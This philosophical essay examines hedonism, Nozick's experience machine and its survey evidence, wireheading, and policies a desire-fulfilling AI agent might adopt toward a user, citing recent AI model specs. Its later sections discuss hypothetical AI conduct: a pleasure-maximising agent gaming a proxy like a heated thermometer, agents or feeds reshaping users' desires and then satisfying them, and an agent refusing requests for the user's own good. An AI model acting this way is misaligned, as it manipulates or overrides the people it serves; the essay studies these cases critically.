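
To turn hedonism into a plan for the future, you also have to believe that everybody's pleasure counts equally, and that a world is better the more total pleasure it contains, minus the pain. A hedonist can reject either claim. She might care how evenly people share the pleasure, or think we have no reason to create happy people who would otherwise never exist.

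But if she accepts both, she should be willing to fill the future with minds made only to feel bliss. Suppose computers can feel pleasure, and the energy that supports one human life could run a thousand small minds, each enjoying itself as much as the human does. She will think it wasteful to choose the human. The small minds would have no friends and learn nothing, and other people would find them dull, but she can reply that their purpose isn't to interest anyone else.

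This is an extreme case of the old complaint that hedonism is a philosophy for swine, because it ranks a pig's pleasures as highly as equal pleasures taken in poetry. Hedonists usually answer that poetry gives more pleasure in the long run. That answer doesn't work here because the small minds together have more pleasure than the human does, so hedonists have to accept the conclusion, and many do.

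### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and it would seem to you that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. The machine would make you feel satisfied without fulfilling your desire. The runner who can't break three hours would have the experience of finishing in 2:59 and never find out that she hadn't run.

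Nozick thought most people would refuse to spend their lives in the experience machine, and that they would be right to refuse. They want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought someone who has floated in a tank for years isn't brave, kind or witty. Finally, they want contact with a reality that people didn't make.

His 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reprints, removes some practical reasons for refusing. Friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and everyone else can have one too, so you don't need to stay behind to help anyone. You forget that you plugged in, and you can set the machine to surprise you.

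If most people still refuse, that would not prove hedonism false, since most people could value wealth for its own sake without wealth being good in itself. The argument against hedonism is that people value contact with reality, and the best explanation is that this contact is good for them. Hedonists can therefore answer by finding a better explanation of why people value it.

Dan Weijers asked students to explain their choices in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). Of the 79 students who read Nozick's original story, 66 chose reality. About a third of them gave reasons that broke the rules of the story, such as a worry that the machine might not work. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Guido Löhr found that 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality imagined the case incorrectly in some way, compared with 39 per cent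 of other people. For example, one philosopher objected that his girlfriend would be sad.

These mistakes weaken the evidence, but critics of the surveys sometimes overcount them. Weijers counted students who called the machine unnatural as having overactive imaginations, although Nozick himself gave its artificiality as a reason to refuse it.

### People who are told they are already inside

Felipe De Brigard reversed the story. He asked students to imagine that a stranger tells them their whole life so far has been a computer program and offers to unplug them. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that when De Brigard told students nothing about their real lives, 54 per cent wanted to leave. When he told them they were really in a maximum-security prison, 13 per cent wanted to leave. When he told them they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, they split evenly.

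De Brigard concluded that people are attached to whatever life they already have. Psychologists call this attachment status quo bias when it is irrational. It would explain why people who think they are in reality want to stay there, and why many who imagine themselves in the machine want to stay in it.

Status quo bias can't be the whole explanation. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) points out that in the reversed story the bias favours the machine. Yet 54 per cent said they would leave the only life they knew for one they knew nothing about. Leaving would also mean losing everyone they had ever met, so those who chose to stay may have done so out of loyalty rather than bias. De Brigard had only 24 students in each group, and he never asked them Nozick's original question.

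Weijers tried to remove status quo bias in both directions. He asked students to advise a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and who had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Fifty-five per cent told Boris to choose the machine. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers attributes about 12 points of the roughly 40-percentage-point shift from Nozick's story to neutralising the status quo, another 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 16 to removing other distractions. By his figures, status quo bias explains less than a third of the shift.

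Rowland gave people the same story but made Boris equally happy either way, and more than 90 per cent told him to choose reality. This is weaker evidence against hedonism than it seems. Hedonism implies that Boris's choice makes no difference, but even a person who is 95 per cent sure that hedonism is true should tell him to choose reality, because he loses no pleasure by it and reality might be worth something. To find out how much people value reality, a study has to give them a choice in which reality means less pleasure.

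| Survey | The choice | People | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Weijers, 2013 | Your own life or the machine | 79 | 16% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | You are already inside, and really in prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | You are already inside, and hear nothing about your real life | 24 | 46% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | You are already inside, and really rich in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers, 2013 | Boris, who is happier in the machine | 77 | 55% |
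| Rowland | Boris, who is equally happy in both | 81 | 10% |
| Weijers, 2018 | Your own life or the machine, in a clearer version | 140 | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 | The same, but your family and friends have all chosen machines of their own | 101 | 68% |

The last two rows come from separate groups of American adults whom Weijers recruited online. In the earlier version, 42 per cent chose the machine. In the final version, you will never see your family and friends again whatever you choose, and 68 per cent chose it. Much of what people want from reality therefore seems to be the people in it. The 58 per cent who turned down the machine in the earlier version seem to have wanted their actual family and friends, since it already offered enhanced copies of everyone they loved, with far more enjoyment. This makes it harder for a hedonist to say that they were just avoiding loneliness.

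Rowland's own interpretation fits the table best. He suggests that many people think contact with reality is good for them but pleasure is better, so they will give up that contact for a large enough gain in pleasure. Such people aren't hedonists, though their view is close to hedonism. A hedonist can still say they are wrong, or that they care about some things besides their own good.

### Pleasure with nothing else

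Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven suspected that the tank and the electrodes put people off. In their surveys, 29 per cent would accept the machine, 53 per cent would take a pill that gave them similar pleasure, and 89 per cent would take a pill that made them function better. This suggests that about half of people would accept pleasure that their circumstances didn't justify. It doesn't show that people rejected the machine only because the equipment put them off, since the pleasure pill also leaves them among real people and objects and changes only how they feel about them.

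Wireheading is a harder test, because even Nozick's machine offers more than pleasure. You could use it to do philosophy or spend years on an imaginary symphony. Kelly Inglis therefore asked people at a Chinese university about a machine that gives every sentient being a constant heroin-like high, without any virtual world. Only 5.3 per cent thought this was a good future that we should try to bring about.

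That survey is the closest to the question of what to build, and its result gives very little hope that the public will embrace wireheading. It is weaker evidence about what is good for people. Heroin makes most of us think of squalor and early death, and some of Inglis's participants may have thought the machine would be boring, which pure pleasure can't be. Real brain stimulation has sometimes produced more craving than enjoyment, but a hedonist would recommend only a kind that produced enjoyment.

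De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, defends the experience machine by pointing to people who find meaning and fulfilment in virtual worlds such as Second Life. Their experience is a good reason to doubt that a life has to take place among physical objects to be worth living. It gives little support to wireheading, though, because the other people in Second Life are real.

### The paradox of hedonism

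Mill decided after his breakdown that people find happiness only by aiming at something else. This is the paradox of hedonism, and the classic argument for it comes from the English clergyman Joseph Butler, in sermons published in 1726. Butler distinguished self-love, the general wish for one's own happiness, from desires for particular things such as honour, power, or the good or harm of another person. A man who enjoys his friend's success must already care how his friend does. If he had only self-love, he would want to be happy but would have no other desire whose satisfaction could make him happy.

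Butler's argument covers a great many of the best pleasures, but not every pleasure, since you can enjoy the smell of jasmine without caring about it beforehand.

Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century hedonist, accepted most of this. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he observed that we continually act on impulses that aim at something other than our own happiness. A man who has gone too long without food may eat more than he knows is good for him, because he wants the food and isn't calculating his pleasure. Sidgwick concluded that the pursuit of one's own pleasure is "practically self-limiting", meaning that you have to put pleasure partly out of your mind to get the most of it.

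He didn't think this made hedonism futile, or even hard to practise. People often forget their original goals. Someone who takes up tennis purely for enjoyment may come to think only about her backhand, and enjoy herself more as a result.

The paradox is also about what a person aims at, which needn't be what her agent aims at. A father planning a birthday party wants the children to have fun, while the children want to win at musical chairs. Whether an agent could do the same for everyone depends on why the paradox arises:

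- People may be bad at predicting what they will enjoy. An agent that predicted better could simply tell them, and they could then pursue pleasure directly.
- The greatest pleasures may come from things like friendship, which you can't have if you value your friends only for the pleasure they give you. In that case people must keep caring about their friends, and the agent mustn't talk them out of it.
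- Pleasure may consist in wanting something to be so and believing that it is, as in Heathwood's wider theory. In that case, a woman whose only desire was to be pleased would be pleased if and only if she believed that she was. Until she believed it she would have no evidence for it, so a reasonable person could never get started.

To rescue the woman in the last case, an agent would have to give her something else to want, such as music, because more of what she already wanted wouldn't help. On the felt-quality view, the agent could cause the feeling directly, so she wouldn't need anything else to want.

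So the paradox counts against a future full of people who care only about pleasure, not against a future full of pleasure. If wireheading works, though, what those people care about may not matter.

### The thermometer and the lamp

The philosopher Elijah Millgram sees pleasure as an indicator that things are going well. If he is right, we attend to pleasure when deciding what to do for much the same reason we check a thermometer when deciding whether to light the stove.

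Suppose the thermometer on the wall reads 14°C. You could raise the reading by lighting the stove, which would warm the room, or by holding the thermometer to a lamp, which would leave the room at 14°C. The reading was useful because it depended on the room's temperature, and with the lamp it no longer does.

Aiming at the thermometer reading makes a misleading reading much more likely. A caretaker who wants a warm room has no reason to heat the thermometer with a lamp, but one who is paid according to the reading will probably do so if lamp oil is cheaper than coal. An agent that maximised pleasure would likewise look for the easiest way to produce it, which might have nothing to do with whether anyone's life was going well. On Millgram's view, wireheading is like heating the thermometer with the lamp.

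Hedonists have a good reply to the comparison between pleasure and a thermometer reading. Feeling wonderful may be good for the person who feels it, whereas a high reading does nothing for the thermometer. The comparison works only if a good life is something other than a pleasant one, which hedonists deny. They can say that pleasure is what makes a life good, rather than a measure of how good it is.

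It also matters what pleasure indicates. Carruthers thinks it represents what helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. If we should always prefer what an indicator stands for to the indicator itself, we should prefer having many grandchildren to being happy, and few people would agree. Millgram's view is more convincing about friendship. If you took a drug that made every evening feel like one with close friends, you might not notice that your friends had stopped calling. You would have lost them without feeling the loneliness that would have prompted you to call.

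A hedonist will count that as a loss only if it leads to less pleasure later, which a reliable agent could prevent. So the indicator view gives people who must look after themselves a strong reason not to wirehead, but it doesn't refute hedonism.

Hedonists also face a measurement problem, because an agent can't observe people's pleasure directly. It has to rely on smiles, brain scans or what people tell it, and any of these can suggest more pleasure than there is. The rats that kept pressing a lever to stimulate their brains in Olds and Milner's experiment seemed to feel intense pleasure, but they may have wanted the stimulation without enjoying it.

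### When pleasure no longer needs a life

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) notes that the main theories of wellbeing mostly agree about how to help people today, because money, health and education tend to bring people more pleasure, more of what they want, and more friendship and knowledge. But this agreement depends on our present circumstances. A civilisation that could design new kinds of minds might produce bliss without friendship or knowledge, or beings who got everything they wanted and felt very little.

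At present, if you want more pleasure in the world, you have to improve the life of some person or animal, because nothing else feels pleasure. With better technology, you might be able to produce pleasure without a whole life around it. You could simulate the moment when a man hears that his girlfriend will marry him, and run it repeatedly. This would take far less computation than simulating the years in which they got to know each other.

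Company might also use too much computing. Suppose a mind takes 1 unit of computing to run alone, plus 0.1 for every other mind it keeps track of. A village of 101 people then takes 1,111 units, because each villager has 100 neighbours. The same computing would run 1,111 hermits. If each villager has 10 units of pleasure and each hermit only 5, the village produces 1,010 and the hermits 5,555. An agent that maximised total pleasure would choose the hermits, although each would be half as happy as a villager.

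Many people who want a future with as much happiness as possible are picturing the village. If they wouldn't be pleased to get the hermits or the repeated proposal, pleasure isn't the only thing they value. They may hope that maximizing happiness would never lead to either, perhaps because a mind needs memories and plans to feel anything. That could be true, but they would be relying on luck. Even if the repeated proposal is impossible, anyone who would reject it if it were possible values something besides pleasure.

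The hedonist can reply that we are judging the repeated moment from outside. We imagine getting bored watching it a million times, but the man is overjoyed every time and remembers none of the other times. Boredom is therefore a bad reason to dislike the scene, though we can still object that he will never actually marry her.

A hedonist could also reply that pleasure counts only when it belongs to something like a whole life. This fits the future most people hope for, but the hedonist then has to explain what a life adds to the pleasure. If the answer is memory, love or growth, it is hard to see why these matter only as a setting for pleasure. The restriction might also exclude the pleasures of animals that make no plans, which few hedonists want to do.

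### Why most happy futures would fall short

Even if hedonism is right, a rich and peaceful future could fall far short of ideal. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a common-sense utopia in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free, and war and needless suffering have ended. They argue that on many views, including hedonism, this would achieve almost none of the value that was possible.

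They measure a future's value by the gambles worth taking for it. Extinction scores 0, and a best feasible future, one humanity would reach only if things went exceptionally well, scores 1. A future that scores 0.5 is exactly as good as a coin toss between the two. They call a future mostly great if it scores above 0.5.

If value has no upper limit and grows in proportion to the resources that produce it, scale matters enormously. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that we could affect at most 20 billion galaxies. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would then achieve one 20-billionth of the value possible.

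Using all the galaxies wouldn't be enough, because some ways of using matter and energy probably produce far more pleasure than others. To suggest how widely experiences vary, Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a survey in which more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. They also quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though they doubt he really would have. Nobody knows how much better a mind designed for ecstasy could feel than an ordinary human mind like Russell's.

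Suppose the best design produces 100 times as much pleasure from the same resources as a happy human life does. A universe full of happy humans would then score 0.01. To reach 0.5, the hedonist would have to devote a share *f* of all resources to the best design, where:

*f* + (1 − *f*) ÷ 100 = 0.5

Just under 49.5 per cent of the reachable universe would have to go to one particular kind of mind, which is unlikely unless somebody deliberately makes it happen.

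A hedonist can rightly say that 0.01 of something so vast is still wonderful. The common-sense utopia contains a hundred billion very happy people, and the fact that there could have been more of them doesn't make them less happy. But if she values the future in proportion to its pleasure, she can't be content with that utopia. To her, a 0.001 per cent chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, would be worth 200,000 times as much as a certainty of the ideal society in the Milky Way. Most people would see that as a reason to doubt her way of valuing the future.

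She could instead hold that value levels off as the future grows, so a modest utopia might already be close to the maximum. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this rarely helps. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilisations, humanity's contribution is so small that its value still grows almost in proportion to its size. If the limit applies only to what humanity adds, and we count good and bad separately, a single star system's worth of misery could keep a civilisation of many galaxies from being mostly great. Counting good and bad together avoids this, but then a tiny change in the balance can turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly perfect one.

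Their argument is more worrying for someone who isn't sure about hedonism. A universe of bliss machines would waste nearly all its potential value if friendship and knowledge matter in themselves, and a universe of rich human lives would waste most of it if only pleasure matters. But if value is proportional to resources, dividing the galaxies equally would give a hedonist and her critic each about half the value of their best future. Neither could expect more from tossing a coin for the whole universe, and the loser might get almost nothing.

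## What an agent that fulfils desires should do

An agent that fulfils desires may have to act without knowing whether hedonism is true, but it still needs a policy for dealing with people. If Joan, who has never had a music lesson, tells her agent that she wants to play the piano well, it could give her the skill overnight, teach her, or hold back so that she can learn. It could also improve the world for pianists in general and then leave her alone in it, or change Joan herself so that she stops wanting to play or loves the way she already plays.

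### Granting each request

If the agent grants Joan's request, it edits her brain while she sleeps and she wakes up able to play Chopin. This respects her judgement, and she doesn't have to explain herself to anyone. She may only want to accompany her choir on Thursday, in which case it would be absurd to make her practise scales for five years.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, makes a related case for following instructions. Its Model Spec publicly describes how it wants its AI models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that OpenAI aims to benefit humanity but doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If the models obeyed only those instructions that OpenAI thought good for society, the company would be making moral judgments for everyone who used them. So a model should help someone write a business plan for a tobacco company without first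 asking them to justify it.

But what Joan asks for may not be what she wants. If she wanted to learn, the edit frustrates that desire, just as telling the nurse the answer would have spoiled her chess problem. Even knowing that the edit is available may make learning look silly. Udell writes in *David Udell's Shortform* that in the world of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, studying to learn would be "just masochism". That is true of somebody who wants only the knowledge. But if Joan enjoys working out a fingering, practising isn't masochism, even though the edit could give her the same skill.

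An agent that grants every request also treats all her requests alike, including the one she makes at eleven at night after getting the same bar of music wrong forty times. Parfit's example of the addict shows that granting a long series of requests can produce a life few people would choose.

### Holding back

Suppose the agent asks Joan what she wants, and she says she wants to learn the piano. It finds her a piano, keeps it in tune, and leaves the learning to her, as it would leave the carpenter to build his own house.

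Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* describes two ways help can harm. It can be so strong that your choices no longer affect the result, or you can believe it is so reliable that you stop trying. Some children with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund never do much, although there is plenty they could do. Joan may likewise practise less if she knows the agent will rescue her recital. Yudkowsky rejects having the agent pretend it won't rescue her and then do it anyway, because people can want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do.

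Holding back is difficult because the agent has to decide when it matters that people do something themselves. In the sixth week, Joan asks for the edit after all. She may be having a bad night, or she may have discovered that she dislikes practising. If the agent refuses her for her own good, she may resent it as much as Alicorn would.

Joan could settle some of this in advance by telling the agent to make her wait a week and ask again. A week's wait is feasible for a pianist but too long for a dying climber who regrets refusing rescue.

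### Setting the rules and leaving people alone

*Free to Optimize* begins with the legal principle that courts should follow precedent. Yudkowsky was surprised to learn that the usual reason for this is predictability, because he had assumed it was just respect for the past. People can sign contracts and make plans if they know how a court will rule. On this view, the law exists to give people a stable place to improve their own futures, rather than to make the world perfect.

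He then imagines an AI that aims to ensure you have at least a million dollars. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. It would have given you the whole million if you had done nothing, though $250 looks like almost no help. A second AI gives you a million dollars regardless of what you earn, then lets you get on with your life.

| What you earn | Total if the AI tops you up to $1,000,000 | Total if the AI gives you a flat $1,000,000 |
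|---:|---:|---:|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

With the top-up, what you earn below a million makes no difference to what you end up with, whereas with the flat gift, every dollar you earn adds to your total. Yudkowsky concludes that the second AI helped you more but controlled you less.

He worries that this makes the value of a gift depend on the details of how the AI reached its decision, since the second AI might have chosen its million so that you would have exactly $1,999,750. One of his readers suggested a simpler test based on what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less. If it would have changed the gift to keep your total the same, it was controlling the result.

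An agent that tops Joan up would steady her fingers in the piano exam just enough for her to pass, so her practice would make no difference to the result. An agent that gives a flat gift would make sure that nobody's hands stiffen with age and that every home has a decent piano, and then withdraw. How well Joan plays would be up to her. Yudkowsky points out that people don't pray to gravity to spare their aeroplanes. They know gravity acts on everyone alike, so they learn how it works and build better aeroplanes.

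But rules that are good for people in general can be bad for an individual. Joan might practise with a faulty technique for ten years while the agent, which could have corrected it in a sentence, said nothing. Another reader doubted that the rules could be simple. A rule that nobody's hands should stiffen is simple, but a rule that hard work should pay off requires something to judge what counts as hard work. Yudkowsky replied that judges also reason in complicated ways, and people can predict them because they think in similar ways. He conceded that a mind much cleverer than ours would be harder to predict. His policy therefore suits simple guarantees, such as healthy hands, much better than anything that requires judgement.

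### Making people more capable

A teaching agent would tell Joan about her technique, notice that her left hand lags, choose pieces slightly too hard for her, and say less as she improved.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) offers a theoretical basis for this policy. Ruan expects AI to make skilled thinking so cheap that prices and profits become a poor guide to what benefits people, and suggests instead measuring an AI system by how much it adds to people's lasting capability to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. By that standard, an agent adds little by playing Chopin for Joan and more by teaching her to play, because she can use the skill for the rest of her life.

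But the overnight edit would also leave Joan with a lasting capability, and if she freely asked for it, it might also meet Ruan's requirement that a system preserve people's agency. So capability alone is no reason to prefer lessons to the edit. The lessons are better only if she would enjoy learning or values having done it herself.

This policy is easier to defend when help works partly because the person receiving it is involved. In Harvard Gazette's *How to reject mediocrity* (2026), the computer scientist Krzysztof Gajos describes spending several years on a tool that suggested antidepressants for patients who had already tried a couple without success. The tool didn't make doctors more accurate, and it drew their attention away from the patient. Doctors made the most difference by talking through the options until the patient felt invested in the treatment, so Gajos and his colleagues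 decided to design for that conversation. This is one team's account of one tool, but it shows how an agent could overlook a person while looking for the best answer for them.

Teaching can also be a nuisance. Someone who asks for a hot bath rarely wants to learn how the plumbing works, and if Joan wants to play three carols at Christmas, she may not want the agent to teach her harmony as well.

### Changing what people want and feel

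The agent could change Joan herself instead of her playing. This makes most sense when the obstacle is in her mind. If she is depressed, like Barbara in front of her match, even the best piano won't please her. Or she may play well alone but be terrified of playing to other people, and ask the agent to take away the fear. She would approve of that change both before and after it.

A larger change has the same problem as the billionaire's pill, because it also changes the desires Joan would judge it by. If the agent makes her adore her own wrong notes, her gratitude isn't evidence that she is better off. When an agent has to change a mind, *31 Laws of Fun* recommends small changes over big ones, because people can't imagine what a big one would be like. Taking away Joan's stage fright would probably count as a small change, but making her love wrong notes wouldn't.

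### How the policies compare

Which policy gives Joan the most pleasure depends on what pleasure is, and the most pleasant policy may not be the most fun.

| Policy | If pleasure is relief | If pleasure is wanting what one feels | If pleasure is a feeling of its own | If fun is what matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant each request | Relief is quick but small, because no want lasts long | Good while her playing still appeals to her | Good, but she misses pleasures she doesn't think to ask for | Poor if she asks for the skill, because she skips the learning |
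| Hold back | She longs for it more, and feels more relief if she succeeds | Good if practising appeals to her | Good if practising feels good | Good if she wants the challenge |
| Set stable rules | Depends on whether she can meet her own wants | Uncertain, because the agent ignores what appeals to her | Uncertain, because the agent ignores how she feels | Good, because her own efforts decide the result |
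| Make her more capable | She slowly learns to relieve more of her own wants | Good, because she hears more in the music to be drawn to | Fairly good, but indirect | Very good, because she keeps finding more to learn |
| Change her wants or feelings | Useless if it only removes wants | Very effective, because it can make her want what she hears | Very effective, because it can cause the feeling directly | Little use unless it helps her enjoy a challenge |

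Changing Joan is the surest way to please her on two of the three theories of pleasure, so an agent built only to produce pleasure would tend to choose it. Teaching her is the surest way only if fun is what matters, but it doesn't do badly in any column. An agent that wasn't sure what pleasure is, or whether only pleasure counts, would therefore have a good reason to teach Joan the things she cares about doing. It should still run her a hot bath when she comes home tired and wants one.

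### Why not offer everything and let people decline?

Perhaps the agent could offer Joan the edit, the lessons and a love of wrong notes, and let her pick. But Yudkowsky's *Harmful Options* argues that extra options can do harm, because people have to spend effort working out which ones to ignore. A perfectly rational person with unlimited time could never lose by having one more, because she could ignore it. Having fewer options can reduce the effort of choosing. A chess program, for example, could be one line long and never lose if the only legal move were always the winning one.

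Yudkowsky adds that losses hurt people about two to two and a half times as much as equal gains please them. Someone who orders one dessert from a menu of fourteen gives up thirteen, so Yudkowsky thinks they will probably be less happy with it than if they had chosen from two. This can't be quite right, because the options we pass up must count for much less than things we lose. If giving up a dessert hurt twice as much as eating one pleased you, choosing between two would score 1 − 2 = −1 and you would be better off with no dessert, but few people feel that way about a menu of two.

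The experiments are mixed as well. Reason (2004) describes studies by the psychologist Sheena Iyengar in which 24 jams seemed to be too many for most shoppers, and students were more likely to write an optional essay when offered six topics than when offered 30. But people choosing from a large range of chocolates enjoyed choosing more, though they found it harder. One of Yudkowsky's readers also pointed to later research that found no significant effect of having more options. These results are weak support for limiting what Joan can have. If a thousand pieces of sheet music overwhelm her, the agent can show her three and mention that there are others.

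Temptation is a more serious problem. Yudkowsky imagines a Devil who makes someone miserable solely by offering wishes that the person never accepts. *Choices are Really Bad* describes a milder, everyday version, in which someone who doesn't want to go to a party would much rather not be invited than have to refuse. In the video game *Deus Ex: Human Revolution*, players can get round almost every obstacle by crawling through vents, and one commenter described how frustrating this is even for players who don't have to use the vents.

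Some offers are also dangerous to accept even once. MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Devil's Offers*, passes on a summary of Yudkowsky's argument that a single failure of resolve could leave a person permanently addicted or with a badly edited brain. Suppose the agent offers Joan the edit every evening, and each time there is one chance in a thousand that she gives in. Over ten years she has to refuse 3,650 times, and her chance of doing so is 0.999^3,650, or less than 3 per cent. This assumes that refusing never gets easier, which is probably too pessimistic, but it shows how someone with a lot of willpower could still be very likely to give in eventually.

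Yudkowsky proposes making more dangerous options harder to reach. People could rewire their own pleasure centres, for example, but only after learning enough neuroscience to do it without help, by which time they would hopefully know better. This relies too much on knowledge to protect people, since some anaesthetists become addicted to opioids despite understanding them extremely well.

### Brennan's friends

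The usual reply is that people can just say no. In *Blahtopias* (2026), the writer Ozy Brennan reports hearing this from friends. A blahtopia is a future that is rather dull and petty but not horrible. Brennan's examples are a world of lawsuits about ceremonial hats, like Saint-Simon's Versailles, and a world where AI fills everyone's day with videos, gambling and gossip tailored to them. These AI feeds produce a lot of what neuroscientists call wanting but not much liking, because they keep people scrolling without leaving them feeling good afterwards.

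Brennan's friends said that they would ignore the feeds and take up blacksmithing or teach themselves quantum physics. If other people wasted a glorious future, they said, that was a "skill issue". Brennan answers that these friends are unusually curious and strong-willed, and that their reply abandons everyone who isn't exceptionally good at finding a worthwhile life without help from society. A reader of a draft raised the case of children. A child who grows up with an AI companion that is always awake and never says the wrong thing may not learn how to enjoy other people, who sometimes say the wrong thing. That child wouldn't have rejected human company, because they would never have known it as an alternative.

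Brennan takes the charge of paternalism seriously. Many people think Brennan's life must be sad because Brennan is trans and polyamorous and gives a lot of money to charity. Brennan would strongly object if they tried to intervene. The difference, Brennan says, is that Brennan likes living that way.

That is a good answer for the man who scrolls until three in the morning and wishes he hadn't, but it gives no reason to interfere with one who is happy with how he spent the evening. It is also less useful for the child, because the feed has helped to form what the child likes.

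A reader of *Harmful Options* asked whom you would trust to take your choices away. Yudkowsky replied that adults are very rarely justified in doing this to other adults who haven't chosen to trust them, though he thought it might be different for a superintelligence. But an agent can avoid much of the harm without taking choices away, by no longer offering them unprompted. If Joan hears about the edit only when she asks, she keeps the option without having to refuse it 3,650 times.

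### How AI researchers frame the choice

The same dispute now appears in research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) was written by researchers from universities and companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It argues that alignment research has focused on preventing harm, and that an AI can avoid every listed harm without doing anyone much good. The paper calls for AI that supports human flourishing, which includes health, purpose and close relationships as well as pleasure.

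To avoid paternalism, they want people to decide for themselves what flourishing involves. They distinguish "consented guidance", where a person authorises an AI to help her behave in line with her deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", where somebody else chooses the goals. If Joan tells her agent in January to nag her about practising, its nagging in March is consented guidance, even if it annoys her.

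Consent answers the charge of paternalism much better than good intentions do, but it needs a rule about when Joan can withdraw it. If she can withdraw it instantly, the agent will stop nagging on the evenings when she had wanted it to continue. If she can never withdraw it, her decision in January binds her for life. A waiting period, like the one for the edit, is a reasonable compromise.

Ruan points out that AI systems influence what people want while responding to it, so a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it has created, strengthened or narrowed. Consent doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the agent suggests easy arrangements of pop songs because Joan finishes them and asks for more. Two years later she wants nothing else, and the agent has recorded hundreds of fulfilled requests. It has changed what she wants only by granting requests, without giving her a pill. Her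 requests would be better evidence of what she enjoys if the agent had sometimes played her something different.

OpenAI's October 2026 revision of the Model Spec tries to find a middle ground between obeying people's words and overruling them. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. The revision has five values, and the foundational one is faithfulness to human intent. Another is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

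In passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns against two mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases the user didn't foresee, while one that privately decides what the user "really" wants risks paternalism. If a user might regret sending an angry email, the model can point this out and help them think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction that they will regret it as their decision not to send it. *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (Infobae, 2026) reports that a model comparing job offers may use priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as regular hours, if it tells the user what it is assuming and lets them correct it.

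This would work well on Joan's first evening. The agent would ask whether she wants to learn or just to be able to play, and do as she says. Her request in the sixth week is harder. Mowshowitz reads the document as telling models to warn people who are making a mistake and then let them make it, so the agent would remind Joan why she started and then edit her brain. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach anyone what to do in difficult cases.

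Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models contains the same tension. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter*, Claude should treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. Storyboard18's *Anthropic updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ with sharper focus on ethics and safety* reports that Claude should also serve users' long-term flourishing and not just their immediate interests. Joan has decided to carry on at eleven at night, after the fortieth wrong bar, but going to bed might serve her long-term flourishing better.

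These documents describe the companies' aims, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that OpenAI's current models don't fully meet the new version. They also concern assistants whose mistakes people can often correct. Someone who sends an angry email can apologise in the morning, but if the agent gives Joan the skill, she can never find out what it would have been like to learn it. OpenAI asks its models to minimise irreversible actions, but since the October revision users can explicitly override the principle that covers this, so Joan could tell the agent to give her the skill anyway.
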